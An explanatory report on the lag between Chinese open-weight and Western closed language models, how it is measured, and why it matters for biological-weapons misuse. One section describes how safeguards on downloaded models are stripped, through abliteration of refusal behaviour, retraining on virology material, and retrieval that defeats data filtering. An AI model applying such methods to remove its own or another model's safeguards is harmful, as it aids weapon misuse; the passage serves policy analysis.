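# How far Chinese open-weight language models trail Western closed models, and what that lag is worth for biological security

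## The two kinds of model, and why the months between them matter

Large language models produce text and code, and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer, by predicting what should come next in a sequence. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The strongest closed models come mostly from American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and they reach a given level of ability some months after the best closed models do. This lag interests people who work on biological security because an ability that could help someone make a weapon tends to appear first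 in a closed model, where the company can control who uses it, and only later in an open-weight model, where no one can.

### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that hold what it has learned. To produce text, the model turns the words it receives into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights, and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a word. Training adjusts the weights over trillions of fragments until the predictions are good, and the weights then stay fixed. The software that runs the model is public, so anyone who has the weights file has the model.

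Getting one takes little skill. Z.ai's download page for its GLM-5.3 model includes two commands that install the necessary software, fetch the weights and start serving the model. Hardware is the bigger obstacle. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the model has about 744 billion parameters. Z.ai stores each as one byte, so the file is roughly 740 gigabytes. Even compressed versions need powerful hardware, but a person can rent it. There are also smaller models that fit on a consumer graphics card, and according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, these match the best models of a year earlier.

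According to The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, the developer of a closed model can see what users ask, add safeguards that block dangerous requests, and stop users from retraining the model to remove those safeguards. The developer can also withdraw the model. In September 2026, DeepSeek announced in *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that from the 14th it would send every request for its older V4-Pro to the new model. The change did not affect people who had already downloaded V4-Pro, whose weights DeepSeek had put online in April.

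Some developers attach legal conditions to their open-weight models. Moonshot's licence for its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, lets people use, modify and redistribute it, but a company that sells it as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review of hosting companies above a revenue threshold, which Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* gives as $10 billion. These terms constrain large companies, but not someone running a private copy who intends to break far more serious laws.

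### The developers and their releases

DeepSeek became widely known outside China in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems in steps before it answers. Its main models are the V series. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen family, which runs from small models to very large ones. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes Kimi. Its K2 model, released in July 2025, had a trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. Z.ai, which makes the GLM line, is the international brand of the company Zhipu, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Tencent and MiniMax also publish large models. Observers usually compare all of these with OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which are closed.

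The table lists leading open-weight releases, with separate dates for when each model first became usable online and when its weights were released. DeepSeek's dates come from the release log in its API documentation (DeepSeek, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Announced | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Meta (US) | July 2023 | July 2023 |
| Qwen2.5 | Alibaba | September 2024 | September 2024 |
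| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 | same day |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | same day |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December 2025 | same day |
| DeepSeek-V4 (preview) | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | same day |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 3 August 2026 | planned for the following week |
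| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | about two weeks later |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 10 September 2026 | same day |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 |

Until mid-2026, a model's announcement date and the date its weights were published hardly differed. Since then, several developers have sold access first and published the weights later. Moonshot waited eleven days with Kimi K3 and twelve with K3.1 Pro. Z.ai waited two weeks, which it says it spent on safety evaluation and hardening. Tencent waited only two days with a smaller model, Hy4 flash, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026). Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so a twelve-day wait is a tenth or more of the lag. Counting from the announcement therefore makes open-weight models look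 closer to closed models than they are.

The interval may be growing. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November and will publish its weights once it has finished its safety measures. Z.ai has set no date, and Xataka suspects a commercial motive behind the safety explanation, since customers must pay for a subscription in the meantime. MiniMax announced M4 on 3 December and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after internal and outside safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). In early December 2026, neither model was open-weight, although both companies have a reputation for openness.

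DeepSeek's newest generation is also only partly released. V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of its family, has had public weights since September. The larger V4.1-Pro was still unreleased on 8 November, when 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news service, described signs that DeepSeek was testing it on part of its traffic. The evidence was that the model served under the V4-Pro name had gone from solving 24 to solving 32 of one software developer's 50 private test tasks.

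Alibaba has gone back and forth on whether to release the weights of its largest models. It kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, as it had its other top models since late 2025 (*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*). In August it promised the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which would be its first open model of that size (Quartz, 2026). Qwen4-Max followed on 16 November, and Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that it would stay closed. Alibaba offers smaller open models of the same generation instead (TecAdmin, *Qwen4-Max Released*, 2026). One of them, Qwen4-35B-A3B, came out on 4 December, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*. Going by its name, it has 35 billion parameters, about a seventieth of the 2.4 trillion in Qwen4-Max.

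Chinese developers give very different accounts of how close their models come to the American ones. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A month later, MiniMax conceded that M4 trails the best models outside China by a wide margin. Both companies were reporting on their own models, with tests they chose, and neither statement measures the lag.

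### Open against closed, and China against the United States

People often confuse the lag between open-weight and closed models with the lag between China and the United States, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese and most leading closed ones are American. The first lag concerns what anyone can download, and the second what each country's companies can build. The two are equal only while China's best model is open and the best closed model is American.

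Kimi K3 shows that the gap between Chinese and American models can change before the gap between open-weight and closed models does. When K3 was released on 16 July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* contrasted it with an April US government assessment that had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the leading American systems. That claim about the two countries was reasonable to debate. But K3 was then available only through Moonshot's own service, where Moonshot could still monitor users, block requests or close accounts. The gap between open-weight and closed models did not change until 27 July, when K3's weights became available.

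Qwen4-Max is closed, so it counts towards what China can build but not towards what the public can download. If Chinese companies keep more of their flagship models closed, China could catch up with the West while the open-weight lag grows. An American company could shorten the open-weight lag by releasing a strong model's weights, which wouldn't change China's position. Meta did much of the early work on open-weight models with Llama, and Xataka counts Nvidia and Microsoft among the American firms now arguing for open weights.

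"China is six months behind" may be a useful estimate for export controls or market share but the wrong one for misuse. For misuse, the date that matters is when someone releases a capable model for download, whatever country it comes from. Closed Chinese models also matter, because the safeguards on American services do not apply to them. If a Chinese developer guarded a strong closed model loosely, a determined user might not need the weights. But the developer could later tighten those safeguards, which it could not do for a model whose weights it had already published.

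### What Western developers restrict in biology

Biology is a hard subject to guard because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same question. Western developers, most visibly Anthropic and OpenAI, have responded with several layers of restriction, which they began applying to their strongest models in 2025. They train the model to decline certain requests. Filters, which are separate and usually smaller programs, check what the user types and what the model writes, and stop exchanges that look like work on a weapon. Staff use logs of past use to find and ban suspicious accounts. A developer can also offer a less restricted tier to legitimate scientists who need answers the filters would block, after checking their identity and employer. Finally, it can withhold a model altogether, or release it first to a few chosen organisations.

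All but one of these depend on the user's request passing through the developer's computers. The filters are not part of the weights, so a person who runs a downloaded model runs it without them. The developer also can't ban that person's account or restrict the model to approved users. Withholding a release works only until the weights are published, because copies then spread and nobody can recall them. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) notes that once the files of Moonshot's model are out, tracking their use or adding safeguards becomes hard.

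Refusal training is the exception, because it is part of the weights and is copied with them, but it is easy to remove. The Counterfactual describes it as a thin layer of behaviour over knowledge that stays in the model. Skilled users can remove it through abliteration, which edits the weights to erase the internal signal behind refusals, and others can download a copy already altered this way. Users can also retrain the model on specialist material, such as virology protocols, to make it better at the subject its developer wanted to restrict.

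A developer who plans to publish a model can also make it less capable before release. The Counterfactual reports a biology experiment of this kind, called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The models scored close to chance on tests of dangerous biological knowledge and kept their general ability. Their scores on those tests stayed well below those of an unfiltered model even after further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. However, the models could use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool would, and no defence the researchers tried held up against retraining and retrieval together. The models were also very small by current standards, around a four-hundredth the size of Kimi K3.

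Chinese developers have begun to do something similar for cyberattacks. Moonshot removed data on the subject from K3.1 Pro's training. By Moonshot's own figures, the model solved 81% of the problems on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the restriction. If they are right, the restriction lowered the score by about a tenth, and the model that anyone can now download kept most of the ability. MiniMax weakened the cyber skills of the public M4 and will give a stronger edition only to security research institutions that meet its conditions. This is much like the Western vetted-user tiers, and it will last only as long as MiniMax keeps the stronger edition's weights private.

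### The question

Restricting access to a closed model delays misuse only until people can download a comparable model. Suppose a closed model released in January could guide an untrained person through a difficult laboratory step, and its developer blocks such requests from the first day. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears in June, the block has delayed misuse by five months, and tightening the closed model's filters further after that does very little. The length of this window depends on the lag in biology, which may differ from the lag on the coding and mathematics tests that make up most comparisons. How much the delay helps depends on what people defending against an outbreak can finish before the window closes.

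## How to turn test scores into a lag in months

Analysts calculate the lag from models' test scores and public release dates. They first choose which models to compare, usually the strongest open-weight models and every publicly available closed model. They then put all the scores on a single scale, so that a score from 2024 means the same as one from 2026. For each open-weight model, they find the earliest closed model that scored at least as high and count the days between the two releases.

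*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies these steps to major releases between May 2024 and December 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337 on the scale Raschka used. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days earlier, on 1 September. The lag would be 52 days if measured to the day Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and began selling access.

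The 64 days are a release-day lag, the age of the first equally good closed model on the day the open weights appear. The current lag is the time since a closed model first passed the level of today's best open-weight model. On 3 December the best open-weight model was still K3.1 Pro, and the current lag was the age of Fable 5.1, 93 days. The current lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

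Matching time instead counts forward from a named closed model to the first open-weight model that equals it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, on 9 June. By Raschka's figures, its score is between 323 and just under 337, so K3.1 Pro passed it in November. Fable 5's matching time was therefore at most 148 days, and less if another open-weight model matched it first. K3.1 Pro's release thus gives a matching time of 64 days for one Anthropic model and up to 148 for another.

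The release-day lag measures the age of the ability that has just become downloadable, and the current lag measures the lead that closed models hold today. The matching time measures how long a developer's restrictions on a particular model kept its abilities out of general circulation.

Of the three lags, the release-day lag also makes open-weight models look best, because it is measured only when a new model has just narrowed the gap. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days, each time 64 days behind, the current lag would climb from 64 days to 154 before each new release and average 109. An average over every day of the year will therefore exceed an average over release days, even if both come from the same scores.

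### Putting every model on one scale

The second step causes most of the difficulty, because index-makers replace tests once models master them. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for example, is a widely quoted score that the company Artificial Analysis computes from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June 2026. In September the company moved to version 4.3, which uses different tests, and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Putting both scores on one chart would wrongly suggest that Anthropic's models had got worse.

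Raschka avoided this by using a separate series, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which allows comparison over time. Another way is to score old and new models on the same version of the ordinary index. The developer yaroslavvb did this with version 4.1 in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). That version uses hard tests chosen for current models, so models from 2023 all score near the bottom and their order is unreliable. It ranked one of them, Solar Mini, above plainly stronger open models of the same period, and yaroslavvb had to leave it out. The research firm SemiAnalysis instead divides the history into eras and judges Llama 2-70B, Meta's open-weight model of 2023, by four benchmarks that people used at the time. This is fairer to the old models, but it gives up a single scale for all years.

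Points on different scales are not interchangeable. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model in early December, is 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index (368 against 337). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the same two models 18 points apart on the Intelligence Index (65 against 47). Converting either gap into months requires the release dates of earlier closed models.

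METR, a research non-profit, scores a model by the longest task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted curves to METR's data and found that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The lag depends on where along the curves it is measured, because task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag therefore shrinks by 1.6 months with each doubling. Extrapolating the curves far is unwise, since they would meet in fewer than three doublings.

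### Item response theory

Two of the most important estimates are based on item response theory (IRT), which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. If one student gets 60% on a hard exam and another gets 80% on an easy one, you can't tell from the percentages alone who is better. But if enough students have answered overlapping sets of questions, a statistician can estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. Here, the language models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

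The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing body, uses the simplest version, which has one parameter per task. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When a model's ability θᵢ equals a task's difficulty δⱼ, its chance of success is one half. The chance approaches one as ability rises above difficulty, and zero as it falls below. The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For example, a model that solves a task 75% of the time has odds of 3. The odds equal e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. If we divide one model's odds on a task by another's, the difficulty cancels, and the ratio depends only on the difference between their abilities. So if the formula fits, one number per model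 is enough to compare them on any task.

CAISI reports these abilities on an Elo scale, the kind used to rate chess players. A model rated D points higher than another has 10^(D/400) times the odds of solving a task. A 400-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by ten, and a 200-point lead multiplies them by √10, or about 3.16, which CAISI rounds to three.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, also uses IRT. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it combines IRT with Bayesian modelling, which carries the uncertainty in the data through to the final score. Epoch uses a model's overall result on each benchmark and estimates one difficulty for the whole benchmark, whereas CAISI estimates one for every task. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out in June 2024 and August 2025,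 so closed developers gained 20 points in a little under fourteen months.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek published V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and CAISI (2026) released its evaluation a week later. CAISI ran the model on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings. To check its setup, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results, on a test of graduate-level science questions. It had committed beforehand to a list of tests covering cyber attack, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of them were held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public.

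CAISI estimated the abilities by fitting the formula to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave each of the five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject. IRT can estimate a model's ability even when some of its results are missing. For example, a technical fault spoiled the abstract-reasoning run of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. CAISI still gave the model a score, with a wider margin of error. CAISI also estimated part of V4 Pro's cyber result from a subset of the tasks.

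The first two columns below are CAISI's. The others follow from the formula.

| Model | Score (95% interval) | Odds of solving a task, relative to V4 Pro | Chance on a task V4 Pro solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1260 ± 28 | 14.1 times | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 times | 43% |

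How much a fourteenfold difference in odds changes the scores depends on how hard the task is. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, a difference that few tests are large enough to detect reliably. On a hard task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. The mathematics tests were easy for both models: V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on all three, and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On the cyber test of 285 difficult hacking challenges, V4 Pro solved 32% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

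Even that last result works out to only about five times the odds, partly because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. Some are so easy that both models solve them and others so hard that neither does, which pulls the two averages together. The ratio of 14 applies to one task at a time. It is also an average over subjects, since the formula gives each model only one ability, θ. V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test and far behind in hacking, and a single θ can't represent both. An overall score can therefore misstate the gap in any one dangerous subject.

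CAISI estimated the lag from these scores in two ways. It drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones, and found the American line roughly eight months ahead. It also looked for the model whose scores were closest to V4 Pro's, which was GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 260 days (about eight and a half months) before V4 Pro came out. CAISI was comparing countries, but the leading American models in this comparison were closed and V4 Pro was open-weight, so the result also serves as an estimate of how far Chinese open-weight models trail closed American ones.

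Epoch AI's separate index supports the match with GPT-5. V4 Pro scores 149.2, just under GPT-5's 150, and GPT-5 was the first closed model to score that high, so the release-day lag is again 260 days. But four days before V4 Pro came out, Moonshot had published another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.0. The first closed model to score above that was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so K2.6 was 153 days, or five months, behind on release. Epoch's scores therefore support an eight-month lag for V4 Pro, but not for the best open-weight model.

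The choice of scale can matter even more. Using the same subtraction with version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that V4 Pro was level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 2.2 months behind, close to what DeepSeek's own test results suggested. The release dates are undisputed, so the whole difference, from about two months to more than eight, comes from which closed model V4 Pro matches on each set of tests.

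### Seventy-one days and sixteen months

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published on 23 July 2024, was the strongest open-weight model at the time. Raschka estimates that it was 71 days behind the closed frontier at release. But by Epoch AI's scores, it was the first open-weight model to equal the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released 16 months earlier, in March 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, also found that more than a year passed before a Llama model of this size matched GPT-4's ability.

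Both figures can be right because they start from different closed models. Sixteen months is GPT-4's matching time. The 71 days are Llama 3.1 405B's release-day lag, counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Closed models had barely improved in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which scored 126.2 and 128.8 on Epoch's index. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0, so it passed every closed model released in that period at once. If it had scored 126.2, level with GPT-4, its release-day lag would also have been 16 months.

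By this measure, a block on a dangerous use of GPT-4 would have worked for 16 months, and a block on an ability that first appeared in GPT-4o would have worked for 71 days. The first open-weight models to pass GPT-5 on Epoch's index, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, came out in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5.

Release-day lags can also change a lot because of a tiny difference in score. On Epoch's scores, GPT-4o is less than 0.2 points below Llama 3.1 405B, although the margin of error on each model spans more than six points. Applying the rule strictly means skipping GPT-4o and using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June, which shortens the lag from 71 days to 33. The lag also depends on the source. DeepSeek-R1 is 130 days behind by Raschka's count and 34 on Epoch's scores, while Kimi K3 is 95 days behind by Raschka's count and 144 on Epoch's scores. A single release-day lag quoted to the day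 is therefore much less precise than it seems, and the average of many is safer.

### Why eight points came out as four months

Dividing the score gap by the yearly rise in the best closed score, instead of looking for a matching closed model, gives a longer lag than Epoch AI reports. Epoch AI finds that the best closed score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and its earlier estimate was about 15. It also reports that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by 8 points on average between January and May 2026. Dividing 8 by 14 gives almost seven months, and dividing by 15 gives a little over six. Epoch AI reports a lag of four months for the same period, although it compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

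Epoch calculates a lag for each day in the period by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To judge this, it resamples its benchmark scores at random many times (bootstrapping), refits the index each time, and compares the two models. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag is four months under this rule and six months if the open-weight model's actual score must be higher.

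The last day of the period, 28 May, shows how the rule works. The best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points in the edition of the index that Epoch used then, and the best closed model was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4, a gap of almost 8 points. The first closed model to score higher than K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5, which Google had released 191 days earlier. A strict comparison therefore gives a lag of just over six months. But the scores are noisy, and K2.6 may be as good as a model 2 points above it. If it counts as level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which followed in December with 154.2, the lag is counted from 5 February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex with 155.9. The lag is then 112 days, or under four months.

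The four-month estimate counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model when their scores are within the margin of error. It is near the short end of the range that Epoch's data allow, and six months is a better central estimate. With fewer test results and noisier scores, more closed models would fall within the margin of error, and the reported lag would get shorter even if the models were unchanged.

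With the strict comparison, division gives a lag of a little over six to almost seven months, and search gives six. This small difference is unsurprising, because the closed frontier moves in jumps and Epoch's 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to more than nine months at 14 points a year.

Dividing points by a yearly rate works only while the rate holds. Epoch's rate for older models, which answer without reasoning in steps first, is 6 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gap would mean a lag of 16 months. The points and the rate also have to come from the same edition of the index. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average gap of around 7 points and a lag of three months, and compared those 7 points to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 table those two models are only 2.9 points apart, so dividing the old 7 points by the new rate of 14 a year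 would give a meaningless figure of six months.

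## What the estimates have said since 2023

Since 2024, at least ten groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones, or how far China trails the United States. Their figures run from five weeks to about a year. The lag was longest in 2023 and early 2024, nearly disappeared for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, and has since ranged from about one month to nine. But the groups used different tests and definitions, so a smaller estimate from a different group doesn't show that the lag shrank.

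### GPT-4 and the slow match

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when the best open-weight models came from Meta. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released four months later, did not match even GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's cheaper model. SemiAnalysis compared the two models on four tests, covering school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and multiple-choice knowledge questions. It scaled the scores so that the era's best result on each test was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7 and Llama 2-70B averaged 39.9.

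In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Llama 2-70B was 13 points below GPT-4. Yi-34B, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, came within 9 points in November 2023, and Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, came within 5 in April 2024. OpenAI had meanwhile concentrated on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, so the score that open-weight developers had to match hardly changed. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that they took about 14 months to catch up. It counts DeepSeek-V2 as the first model to do so, because its score of 125 was too close to GPT-4's 126 to tell apart. If the model's score had to be at least equal to GPT-4's, the first was Llama 3.1 405B, after 16 months.

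Epoch AI's first study of the question, *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (November 2024), put the lag at about a year. That fit the GPT-4 period, but Epoch later estimated that Llama 3.1 405B had already closed the gap for seven weeks. It rated the model equal to the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Llama's release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini.

### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 models, first released in September 2024, were trained to reason in steps before answering, and they moved the closed frontier ahead again. DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek claimed to have trained it for $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day,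 the largest such loss in US stock market history. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment, and many commentators concluded that China had caught up.

R1 was close to o1 when it was released, but it had not caught up. Raschka counts a lag of 130 days from the o1 preview, which OpenAI released on 12 September 2024. The lag based on Epoch's scores is only 34 days because it starts from the full version of o1, released on 17 December. SemiAnalysis found R1 12.1 points behind the first reasoning model on a new set of tests, about a third of the 35.8-point gap between Llama 2-70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. DeepSeek closed the 12.1-point gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after the o1 preview.

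### Four estimates from the second half of 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber. CAISI did not convert this gap into a lag in months. The announcement was also partly political. It responded to a White House plan that asked for such evaluations, and it quoted the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates".

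CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot published on 6 November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. On one mathematics test, K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, ahead of the 91.8% of GPT-5, which was three months old. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, it scored 56.2%, well below the 66.7% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months old. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, no better than V3.1 and well below GPT-5's 73.5%. The lag in November 2025 was therefore under three months or over five, depending on the subject.

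In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average gap since January 2023 by plotting the best closed and best open-weight scores over time and measuring the horizontal distance between the two lines at every level of ability. The average was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI rounded down to three in its headline, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch AI warned that the gap at that moment probably looked larger than it was, because it did not yet have enough test results for the newest open-weight models. Later results partly confirmed this. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which was released in July 2025 but had no score in the October edition, turned out to be well ahead of DeepSeek's updated R1. But gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Epoch AI had expected to beat R1, scored slightly below it.

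Epoch AI compared the two countries using data to December 2025 and estimated a lag twice as long. It found that the United States had developed every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. No Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag at the end of the year was over eight months, longer than the average.

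Epoch AI noted that the gap between Chinese and American models closely resembles the gap between open-weight and closed models, but its average lag was seven months for Chinese models and 3.5 months for open-weight ones. Part of the difference comes from Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that shortened the open-weight lag in 2024 but not China's. The rest comes from two differences in method. In the country comparison, Epoch AI treated two models as equal only if their scores were within one point, a stricter rule than the margin of error it had used in October. It also averaged over days instead of levels of ability, which gives more weight to long waits between releases.

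### Spring 2026

Between March and May 2026, four organisations published different estimates of the gap, covering nearly the same set of models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. DeepSeek's own report on V4 estimated that the model was three to six months behind. CAISI estimated about eight months for the same model, and Epoch AI estimated four months for the best open-weight models, or six under a strict comparison.

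The 2.7% lead is hard to interpret because it depends on where Arena's scale starts. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the lead would fall to 1.6% without any model having changed. The share of votes that the stronger model would win is more useful. Arena uses an Elo scale, like CAISI's, and the leading models scored around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. A 40-point lead multiplies the odds of winning a vote by 10^(40/400), or 1.26, so people prefer the stronger model's answer about 56 times in 100. That is a small advantage, but voters tend to ask everyday questions that many models answer well, so the lag on difficult work could still be long.

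Other percentages have the same weakness. In July, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a series from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. The gap between Chinese and American models had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. The series does show the gap narrowing, because Bloomberg's analysts repeated one measurement, but it doesn't show how many months a 6% gap represents. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record". That figure continues Bloomberg's series only if both come from the same ranking.

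### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead had vanished

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model, and came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report on it "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag. The German broadcaster DW wrote that China had gone from being up to five years behind to a few months "in what seems like the blink of an eye", although the lag in Epoch's series, which starts in 2023, never exceeds 14 months.

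According to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) less than a week after the release. It also suggested sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week.

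In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of 35 published benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber, biology or chemistry. K3 did less well in the other rankings RedMonk compared, placing third on SWE-bench Verified, about 12% behind the second-place model, and tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical agentic work.

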